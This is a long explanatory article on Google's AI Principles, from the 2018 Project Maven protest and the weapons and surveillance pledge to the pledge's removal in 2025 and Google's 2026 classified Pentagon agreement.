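# Google's 2018 AI Principles, employee pressure, and the 2025 removal of the weapons and surveillance pledges

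## Project Maven and the staff protest of 2018

Google's AI Principles are the company's published rules for its own work on artificial intelligence. Google issued the first version on 7 June 2018, after thousands of its employees had objected to a contract with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). It included a pledge not to build four kinds of AI, among them surveillance that violates international norms and weapons. Google deleted the pledge on 4 February 2025. On 27 April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, a term that leaves Google no binding limits of its own.

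The episode is a test case for employee leverage and the durability of corporate commitments. Employee leverage is how much harm staff can do to an employer by protesting, refusing work or leaving, compared with what the employer gains by going ahead. Durability is how far a commitment still constrains a company once keeping it disadvantages the company.

Google had mostly stayed out of military work before 2017. In 2013 it bought Boston Dynamics, a robot maker with Pentagon contracts, but said it would honour those contracts and seek no new ones, and it sold the company four years later (Fortune, 2018). But according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, was pushing to sell cloud computing to the government, a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. A Pentagon programme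 for analysing drone video offered Google a way into that market.

### What Maven did and what Google supplied

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, on 26 April 2017. Military drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch. In his Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work first assigned the team to field technology that would automate some of the processing of drone video, or help people do it, in the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS).

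Project Maven used computer vision, which is software that finds objects in images. People labelled stored footage, and developers trained algorithms on it so that the software could find and classify the same kinds of object in new video. The software would then alert an analyst, who decided what to make of them. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran the project, said there would initially be 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said that AI would not be selecting targets any time soon.

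Accounts differ on how well Maven's software worked at first. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from military users. The journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people for a later book on Maven, gives a less flattering account, which Kraus (2026) summarises in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. The special operators who received the first algorithms in Somalia thought them useless and disconnected them. After a contractor helped the operators, the software sometimes spotted people and vehicles, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Manson's account is preferable because it draws on more witnesses and more hindsight.

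Cukor had said that the Pentagon could build such a system only with commercial partners. Google won its part in September 2017, after what Aileen Black of its defence sales team called a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quoted her from internal emails that reached the press the following spring. The Pentagon's contract was with ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in northern Virginia, and Google worked as that company's partner, which kept Google's name from public view. Black told colleagues that the terms also barred press releases without mutual consent, and that the Defense Department would not mention Google without Google's approval.

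In public, Google described its contribution as "open-source object recognition software available to any Google Cloud customer". That may have been true of the underlying software, but Google's staff also worked with the military on the product. According to an internal timeline that The Intercept obtained, a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the Air Force analysts who would use it. A week earlier, the general overseeing Maven had met 50 members of the team at a Google laboratory. The engineers were working on detection, classification and limited tracking of objects, adjusting the user interface with the military, and considering "more challenging use-cases".

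### What the contract was worth

Employees heard one figure for the contract from Greene and later read others in the press.

| Figure | What it referred to | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | The contract, as Greene described it to staff | A company meeting after the news broke, as The Intercept relates |
| $15 million | Google's share over 18 months | Black's email of September 2017 |
| $25–30 million | The total deal | The same email |
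| $250 million a year | Expected spending once the programme had grown | The same email |

Only the first two figures contradict each other. In an internal note of 8 June 2018, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), Greene admitted that the $9 million figure was wrong, though she gave no correct number in the quoted passage. She wrote that she had not corrected it sooner because the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle".

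Black wrote, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept read the $250 million as revenue that Google expected for itself, but it could equally have meant the Pentagon's whole budget for the programme, of which Google would have received only a part. Either way, the figure was a salesperson's forecast and not part of what Google had signed.

Google stood to gain more from the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, or JEDI, than from Maven. The Pentagon was about to award JEDI, a cloud computing deal worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud, and she described the speed with which officials were now handling Google's security certification as "priceless". Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018) quotes a senior defence official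 who similarly called Maven a "pathfinder" for later collaboration.

### The disclosure and the letter

Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned in the September emails that the deal was "red meat to the media" and worried that the press would report that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Black thought the news would get out anyway and suggested that Google release it on its own terms, but the company made no announcement.

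Most employees outside the cloud division learned of the contract in February 2018, five months after Google signed it. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an account on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group. In the same account, Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, calls the discovery "a watershed moment" and says the company would have crossed a significant line if it had been able to do such work without dissent. In a separate dispute already under way in the cloud division, a group of engineers, later known to colleagues as the Group of Nine, had refused early that year to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's and that would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that this refusal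 was a catalyst for the larger protest.

The public learned of Google's involvement on 6 March, when the technology site Gizmodo published *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018). On the same day, Google confirmed it and The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) revealed the role of ECS Federal.

Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported in the New York Times on 4 April that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The letter, published in full in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, opens with "Google should not be in the business of war". It asks Pichai to cancel Maven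 immediately and, going well beyond that contract, asks Google to draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

Greene had already assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, because the military could easily use the product for such tasks after delivery. They rejected the argument that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation made the work less risky for Google, whose products had billions of users. The several thousand signatories, who would themselves have been hard to replace, also made a business case, predicting lasting damage to Google's brand and to "its ability to compete for talent".

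The number of signatories rose from nearly 4,000 in mid-May to more than 4,000 by early June, or about 5 per cent of full-time staff by Bloomberg's estimate. In *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Kim (2018) gives a figure of nearly 5,000, higher than other reports from that month.

### Management's answer

Google defended its work by saying that the software flagged images for human review, was "for non-offensive uses only", and was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. General Steve Wilson, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, backed the company at a public event in April, saying that Maven automated repetitive tasks and did not use machines "in a targeting function".

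The term "non-offensive" was accurate if it meant that the software neither chose targets nor fired at them, but it is hard to defend if it meant that the work had no part in attacks. Work's memo tied the project to the campaign against ISIS, and Cukor had spoken of helping "weapon systems to detect objects". The Pentagon had announced, as The Intercept noted, that intelligence analysts had used Maven for drone strikes in the Middle East within about half a year of its launch. Google's product was probably not involved in those early strikes because, according to the internal timeline, Air Force analysts would start as its main testers only in June 2018. But one purpose of the programme Google had joined was to help analysts find things that the military might then bomb.

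Greene and other managers held several sessions at which speakers for and against Maven debated it in front of staff. At a company meeting in the second week of April, Greene said that Google was drafting ethical principles for the use of its technology and would not take on more work on Maven or anything like it until the principles were in place. People at the meeting told Defense One that she regretted not having had such principles before signing the contract. She repeated that Google would not build weapons for the Pentagon but did not define "weapons". Several employees came away unimpressed, and some were surprised to learn that the company was considering a bid for JEDI.

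The idea of written rules predated that meeting, since Google had mentioned "policies and safeguards" in its first statements about Maven. Greene added the condition that new work of this kind would have to wait for the rules.

### Resignations and outside support

By May Google had still not published the principles, and some employees resigned rather than wait. Gizmodo (2018), which first reported the resignations and spoke to several of those leaving, put the number at "about a dozen". It called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Later reports that month and in early June gave "nearly a dozen" and "at least a dozen". Only Kim gives "dozens", in the introduction to an interview with an organiser of the campaign, without giving a source. About a dozen is therefore the best-supported number.

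Their reasons went beyond drones. Some thought people, not algorithms, should do work that could end in killing, or that Google should do no military work at all. Others complained that executives had grown secretive and stopped listening. One said the turning point was realising "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google". Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who joined in 2011 and left in April, told Bloomberg that managers seemed surprised by the reaction after they explained more about the programme.

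Academics also backed the employees in the same weeks. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, published their appeal to Google's leaders, the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. It started with more than 90 signatories, according to *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, a notice from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. By 25 June it had 1,179, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The academics endorsed the employees' demand to end the contract, and wanted Google to keep its users' personal data out of military operations and support a ban on autonomous weapons.

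The academics mainly argued that as commanders came to trust Maven's software, they would be tempted to reduce human review and eventually drop it. The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board the drones themselves. The academics also objected to the present use. The United States had carried out strikes on people it had not identified by name but had judged suspicious from patterns in surveillance footage, and the academics held that more accurate image recognition would not make such strikes lawful or fair. Neither side could settle the forecast about human review in 2018, but the objection to these strikes did not depend on how the technology developed, and Google's assurance that a human would review every image did not address it.

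### The decision not to renew

The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May. On the morning of Friday 1 June, Greene told the cloud division at its weekly meeting that the contract would end on schedule in March 2019. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to remarks obtained by Bloomberg. She also said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), which cites three people who were there.

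The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately, but it kept working on Maven for another nine months. Kraus notes that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract expired. People with knowledge of the announcement told The Intercept that the company had not committed to refusing other military AI contracts. It was still pursuing JEDI. Even so, Google had given up the follow-on business its sales team had been counting on, and The Intercept (2019) later described the decision as a major concession to the workers.

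The employees had also asked for a written policy, and six days later, on 7 June, Google published its AI Principles. The principles barred work on weapons but did not rule out selling to the military.

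## What the 2018 pledge ruled out and how Google applied it

Sundar Pichai announced the AI Principles in a blog post, *AI at Google: our principles*, where Google described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They open with seven objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit these principles. The pledge follows, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". Google promised only to "assess" projects in view of the objectives, but it said it would "not design or deploy" AI in the four areas listed under that heading.

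### The wording of the four exclusions

The list begins with technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google said it would proceed only with safety constraints and if "we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Google weighed the benefits and risks itself, and the test ruled out no particular kind of project. The objective on social benefit already contained almost the same test, so it is hard to think of a project that this exclusion would have stopped but the objectives would have allowed.

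The weapons exclusion was stricter and made no exception for benefits. It covered weapons and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Peter Asaro, who had helped write the academics' letter to Google's leaders, called this part "really strong", according to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. But most military software is not a weapon, and whether the exclusion covered such software depended largely on the word "principal". An image classifier with many uses can help an army find people to kill without that being its main purpose. The word "directly" also narrowed the exclusion. If software flags a truck, an analyst studies it and a commander orders a strike, Google could argue that the software contributed to the injury only indirectly. The word "implementation" broadened the exclusion to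 include harmless designs put mainly to harmful use.

Google also ruled out "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". It could therefore still build surveillance tools that kept within those norms, but it had to decide which norms counted. "Who and what dictates the norm?" Asaro asked, noting that standards differ widely around the world. In its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, Google conceded that countries often disagree about what counts as surveillance and that people understand "norms" differently. It was still piloting a company-wide framework for judging such projects, so it seems to have applied this exclusion for about four years without a common method. Any acceptable use had to meet minimum standards of legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Reviewers looked at the type of surveillance, who would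 use it, and safeguards such as compulsory face blurring.

The last item was "technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This exclusion depended on a technology's purpose, so a system built for a lawful end could be allowed even if customers often used it unlawfully. The words "widely accepted" left out principles on which states disagree. For example, governments were still discussing a ban on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2018, so a machine that chose its own human targets might not have breached this exclusion. It would, however, have breached the exclusion on weapons.

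All four exclusions applied to AI that Google itself designed or deployed. They did not cover ordinary computing, and it was unclear how far they covered what customers did with Google's tools. Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* on the same day that the company "can not control all downstream uses of our technology". The objective on suitable uses partly filled this gap, but only by listing factors for Google to weigh: how close a technology was to a harmful use, whether it was unique or generally available, how large its impact would be, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one.

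Google also said it would keep working with governments and the military in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Google did not promise to keep the list unchanged. In the June post, it expressed "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Google's *AI Principles*, a separate document in circulation by 2024, ends the list of exclusions with the plainer statement that "this list may evolve." Neither text sets out a procedure for changing the list or requires Google to give notice. The Associated Press noted in CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* that Pichai did not specify how Google would be accountable for keeping to the principles.

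### Other promises about military AI

The leaders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in January 2014, secured a separate promise from Google that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported in 2024. The legal form of that promise is uncertain. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (software that could match people at intellectual tasks generally) that DeepMind might build. His account rests on anonymous sources and does not mention a term on military use. But in an April 2025 TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, the interviewer said that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had signed a contract barring military use. Hassabis did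 not dispute this and replied that "we've updated things recently", partly because of geopolitical uncertainty.

The promise did not last, whatever its form. The ethics board met only once, according to TIME, and the AI Principles soon replaced it. DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind.

Six weeks after Google published the AI Principles, some of the same people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), promising to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reports that DeepMind signed as an organisation and Hassabis as an individual. Common Dreams (2018) also names DeepMind's other founders,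 Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research. Neither report lists Google as a signatory.

This promise was narrower than Google's because it covered only systems that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. Conn notes that it did not cover the drones of the time, which people controlled, so it would not have applied to Project Maven. It was stricter than Google's about the systems it did cover, since it forbade even support for such weapons and had no "principal purpose" test.

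A contract clause works differently again, because it binds two parties and a court can enforce it.

| Promise | Who made it | Who could change it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge, June 2018 | Google | Google alone | Google's own reviewers and executives |
| DeepMind sale term, 2014 | Google, to DeepMind's leaders | Google and DeepMind together, if it was a contract | DeepMind's leaders in principle, though Google now owned their company |
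| Autonomous weapons pledge, July 2018 | Each signatory | Each signatory, by withdrawing | Nobody, though a breach could damage a reputation |
| Contract clause | Google and a customer | Both together | Either of them, in court |

Google's employees had no formal power to enforce any of these unless they happened to be reviewers, executives or signatories.

### Who reviewed projects inside Google

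In December 2018 Google described a review structure with three groups. A "responsible innovation" team of social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and others made the initial assessments, senior experts advised, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. By then Google had completed more than 100 reviews. The reviewers built up precedents, which Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* compares to case law.

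The cloud division, which sold to governments, later had two committees of its own, one to review products and one to review deals. The deal committee consisted of four senior executives who all had to agree, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). It handled custom AI that went beyond Google's generally available products. By that description, it would not have reviewed a military customer's purchase of a standard product.

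Google gave up some business because of these reviews. In 2018 the executive council backed a proposal not to sell general-purpose facial recognition, and Google later released only a restricted tool for recognising celebrities. From 2019 the cloud division turned down products and many custom projects for judging people's creditworthiness because they might disadvantage women and minorities. It then paused all custom work of that kind. In 2021 the council allowed research on large language models to continue but required a full review before any launch. LaMDA, an early Google chatbot model, had gone through eleven reviews by the end of 2022.

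Google reported in its 2022 update that it had conducted hundreds of reviews that year, and that most ended in approval if teams followed the reviewers' suggestions. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching a product, which made the balancing test easier to pass.

Outsiders could see little of this. Google published totals and case studies it had selected, and the refusals it described in detail concerned facial recognition and credit, not weapons. Biometric Update reported that Google scrapped a planned external advisory council in 2019 after more than 2,300 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google consulted outside specialists, including the human rights advisers BSR on surveillance, but they could not veto its decisions.

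Tracy Pizzo Frey, who spent five years putting the principles into practice at Google Cloud, praised the pledge in a 2025 post that VentureBeat quotes, writing that Google "really stood alone in this level of clarity about its commitments". She was defending her own work, but the refusals over facial recognition and credit suggest that the reviewers had some power, although the military cases are a harder test of this.

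### Maven and JEDI

Google never said that Maven broke the new rules. Greene described the contract as "low-res object identification" and said that Google would finish it in a way consistent with the principles. Her position was reasonable under the pledge's wording, because the software's principal purpose was to sort video and people had to act on its output before any strike. The employees could answer that Google was adapting the product for a military that would use it to find targets, which comes close to the pledge's phrase "directly facilitate". The wording allowed either reading, and Google's reviewers were free to choose the narrower one.

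The arrangement after Google left Maven was even less restrictive. In 2019 The Intercept obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that another technology company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's cloud. That company would use basic computing and none of Google's AI services, and Google's internal ethics review had approved the plan. This was consistent with a pledge about AI, but it let Google go on supplying computing power to the project that had caused the protest.

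On 8 October 2018 Google announced that it would not bid for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. This is the clearest public case of Google citing the principles when turning down military business. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes the company as saying it "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles". Google also said that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications. Firstpost explains that Google had provisional clearance to handle data needing "moderate" security, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances.

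Google would therefore have struggled to win JEDI whatever its principles, and withdrawing probably cost it less than the headline figure suggests. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* reports that the company also said it would have competed for portions of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers. Two days later, Edwards (2018) quoted Aileen Black, who had helped to win the Maven deal, as saying that Google was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts of that kind. The ethical reason may still have been sincere, because a sole supplier would have had to host whatever the Pentagon chose to run, while a company bidding for portions could leave out the work it objected to.

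### Project Nimbus

Google accepted much the same uncertainty in 2021 with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Israel's finance ministry said when it announced the deal that the customers would include "the defense establishment". The Israeli government also said that the terms forbade the companies from denying service to particular government bodies or ending it because of boycott pressure. If so, the contract limited Google's freedom to apply its pledge. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, months before the signing, Google's lawyers worried that the services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank.

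Google defended Nimbus by saying that Israeli ministries used its ordinary commercial cloud and had agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It told TIME that the work did not involve highly sensitive or classified tasks, or military tasks connected with weapons or intelligence. But TIME had found in April 2024 that Google had a direct contract with Israel's defence ministry. Google's use policy forbids violence that can cause death or injury, but this rule would be hard to apply if, as several employees told TIME, privacy restrictions left the company with little insight into what government customers did on its cloud.

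Nearly 200 workers at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its staff, made a similar complaint in a letter dated 16 May 2024. They pointed out that Google's statement did not deny that its technology enabled violence or surveillance outside international norms. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate, to cut off military users and to set up a body to keep military clients out. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, told staff in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance and that the terms of service legally bound cloud customers. By August Google had met none of the three demands, according to TIME's sources.

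A supplier can enforce such terms when it learns of a breach and chooses to act. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some cloud services under Microsoft's terms barring mass surveillance of civilians, according to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). Microsoft opened its inquiry only after the Guardian had reported the surveillance.

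### The whistleblower complaint

The Post's article, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) dates to 1 February, is mainly about a former Google employee's complaint alleging that the company breached the pledge in 2024. That July, Google's cloud support desk received a request from an Israel Defense Forces email address. The name on the request matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complaint describes as a military contractor. The sender wanted Gemini, Google's family of AI models, to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. According to internal documents attached to the complaint, Google's staff made suggestions and ran tests, and the customer later said the problem had resolved itself.

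The former employee called Google's ethics reviews "robust" in general but said that the company had a double standard for Israel and Gaza. In August 2025, the former employee sought outside enforcement of a promise that otherwise only Google could enforce, by filing a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The former employee argued that Google had misled investors by violating AI policies it had included in federal filings.

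Google denied any breach. It said it had answered a general question with standard help-desk information, and that the account spent "less than a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for "any meaningful usage". The spending argument is weak. According to the Post, Google's video analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. If that price applied, $200 would cover nearly 39 hours of footage, including the free minutes. The pledge also had no exemption for small customers. A stronger argument would be that Gemini is a general-purpose product whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone, and that the customer, not Google, was deploying it.

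The complaint also has gaps. It links the footage to operations in Gaza without citing specific evidence, and the documents the Post describes do not show what the customer did with the results. The SEC declined to comment, and a complaint does not automatically lead to an investigation.

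## The removal of the pledge in 2025 and Google's military work since

Google deleted the pledge seven months after the help-desk exchange in the whistleblower complaint. On 4 February 2025, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced new AI Principles in *Responsible AI*, a blog post mainly about Google's annual responsibility report. They wrote that they were updating the principles "to focus on three core tenets", but did not mention that Google had removed the list of excluded applications. The 2018 post stayed online, with a line at the top directing readers to the new version.

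### The old and new texts

Google arranged the new principles under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Google proceeds where it believes the benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks | Google proceeds where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
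| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | No equivalent |
| Surveillance that violates international norms | Google will not design or deploy it | No equivalent, only a general promise to promote privacy and security |
| International law and human rights | Google will not design or deploy technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback should align AI with those principles |
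| Harmful uses by others | Google will work to limit them, after weighing four factors | Testing, monitoring and safeguards should mitigate harmful outcomes |

The 2018 principles already made every project subject to the balancing test. The 2025 text keeps the test but drops the three prohibitions that no benefit could override. If a democracy under invasion had asked for a targeting system in 2018, reviewers would have had to refuse because its principal purpose was to injure people, even if they believed it would save lives overall. Since 2025, they have been free to approve such a system because they believe it would save lives. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes the test as "core to these Principles".

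The principles still include a clause on human rights, but it is weaker. Google now promises oversight that aligns AI with international law, human rights, social responsibility and the user's goals. It does not rank them, although a military customer's goals may conflict with international law and human rights. Hassabis and Manyika promised more firmly that Google's work would "stay consistent with" principles of international law and human rights, but that promise appears only in their blog post. Weighing benefits against harms is also a poor way to protect rights, since a large benefit to many people can outweigh a serious wrong to a few.

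ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies, had recorded no further change to the text by 21 October 2026.

### The published reasons

Hassabis and Manyika wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, used by billions of people and becoming as pervasive as mobile phones. That is true, but it is a weak reason for deleting the weapons exclusion, which depended on a technology's principal purpose and so did not apply to most general-purpose tools.

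They also pointed to common standards from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and the US standards agency NIST. Google bases its annual report on NIST's framework, whose four steps for handling risk are governing, mapping, measuring and managing it, but a company can follow all four while building a weapon. Meanwhile, Fortune (2025) noted that American AI companies had fewer binding obligations than before and no longer had to share test results that signalled serious risks.

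Their remaining argument was geopolitical. They described a global competition for AI leadership, said democracies should lead, and wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security". This is their best reason, because someone who thinks democracies need strong armed forces may find it hard to justify refusing them weapons in all circumstances. But it does not explain why Google also dropped its pledge against surveillance that violates international norms, especially as the post lists "respect for human rights" among the values that should guide democracies.

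In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the company over the classified agreement, argues that even someone who accepts the whole geopolitical case can supply a democratic government for some uses and exclude others. Google had done roughly that in 2018. When it deleted its list of excluded uses, it also gave up the clarity that Tracy Pizzo Frey, who applied the principles at Google Cloud, had praised.

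### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Soon after the announcement, Hassabis said that "our values and our intent has not changed", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He went further in April 2025 in Perrigo's TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (2025). Asked whether he had compromised on military use, he said no and added, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He explained that the fundamental point had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and said that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

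Hassabis was right about the balancing test, but Google's published principles had changed substantially. The 2018 exclusions applied "in addition to" the objectives, so the balancing test was never the only rule. Turner holds that weighing is not a principle, because people commit to a principle in advance "so that you can't talk yourself out of it later". That view is too strict, since a company can commit to a method of deciding. But outsiders can check much less against a method than against a list of things a company will not build. Hassabis acknowledged recent updates in the same answer, so he most likely meant Google's general approach and overstated how much its rules had stayed the same.

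In the interview he also distinguished widely available technology from custom work. He said anyone could use open models for anything, while Google's custom work would concentrate on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help. But he also said open models were not quite as good as the best proprietary ones. Gemini is one of these, so Google could still make some difference by refusing to supply it.

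### The Pentagon contracts of 2025

In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Intercept later sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that the terms had engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

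The government blacked out much of the text, and the descriptions are broad enough to fit planning software as well as targeting, so they don't prove that Google built anything the old pledge would have barred. The pledge would have required Google's reviewers to separate any weapons work from the rest, but that requirement ended in February 2025.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined only on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The site handles unclassified material, some of it sensitive, and much of its use is probably office work that Google could have supported under the pledge.

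Google DeepMind's staff asked about this work at a meeting in January 2026. Claw Times reported that Tom Lue, the laboratory's vice president for global affairs, told them Google had a "robust process" for judging defence partnerships and that its "north star" was whether the benefits substantially exceeded the risks. Hassabis said he was "very comfortable" with the approach.

### The classified agreement

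Google signed the classified agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended an existing contract and gave the Pentagon access to Google's models through an API, an interface that lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to the models. The Information obtained the main terms. They allow the Pentagon to use the models for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), and three further provisions leave Google little power to limit that use.

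The first clause concerns the two most disputed applications. In wording quoted by The Next Web, Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Contracts normally create a duty with "shall" or "must", whereas "should" expresses an expectation. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who said the clause puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Even if it were binding, someone would have to decide what oversight was "appropriate", and the clause would not cover surveillance of people outside the United States, which the 2018 pledge did.

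The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. The law therefore sets the limit, and it permits more than many people assume. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

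Google has no veto over how the government uses its AI models, and it also gave up most of its power to restrict that use through safety filters, which block some requests. It agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any safeguard that prevented the government from doing something lawful.

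Google's spokesperson said the company remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The contract gives Google no way to enforce these limits on the Pentagon. A Google DeepMind researcher who criticised the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone, so surveillance and analysis are more immediate concerns. The researcher's main worry about weapons was that the contract would set a precedent for more capable systems.

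OpenAI had also accepted "all lawful use", but on somewhat tighter terms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, after a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed in early March to add protections against domestic surveillance, though they had not yet signed the new wording. Bullock thought the contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and he found no requirement in it to adjust filters. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. However, OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undo the protections.

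The classified agreement is also hard to reconcile with the balancing test, the one rule Google kept. Turner asks how Google can weigh benefits against harms if it cannot know what the Pentagon will do with Gemini. Google could have weighed the agreement as a whole by estimating how a democratic government would typically use Gemini, but it would have little chance to correct that estimate, since the Pentagon need not report how it uses Gemini on its classified networks. Turner writes that even Anthropic, which had stricter terms, does not know what part, if any, its model Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

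### The drone-swarm contest

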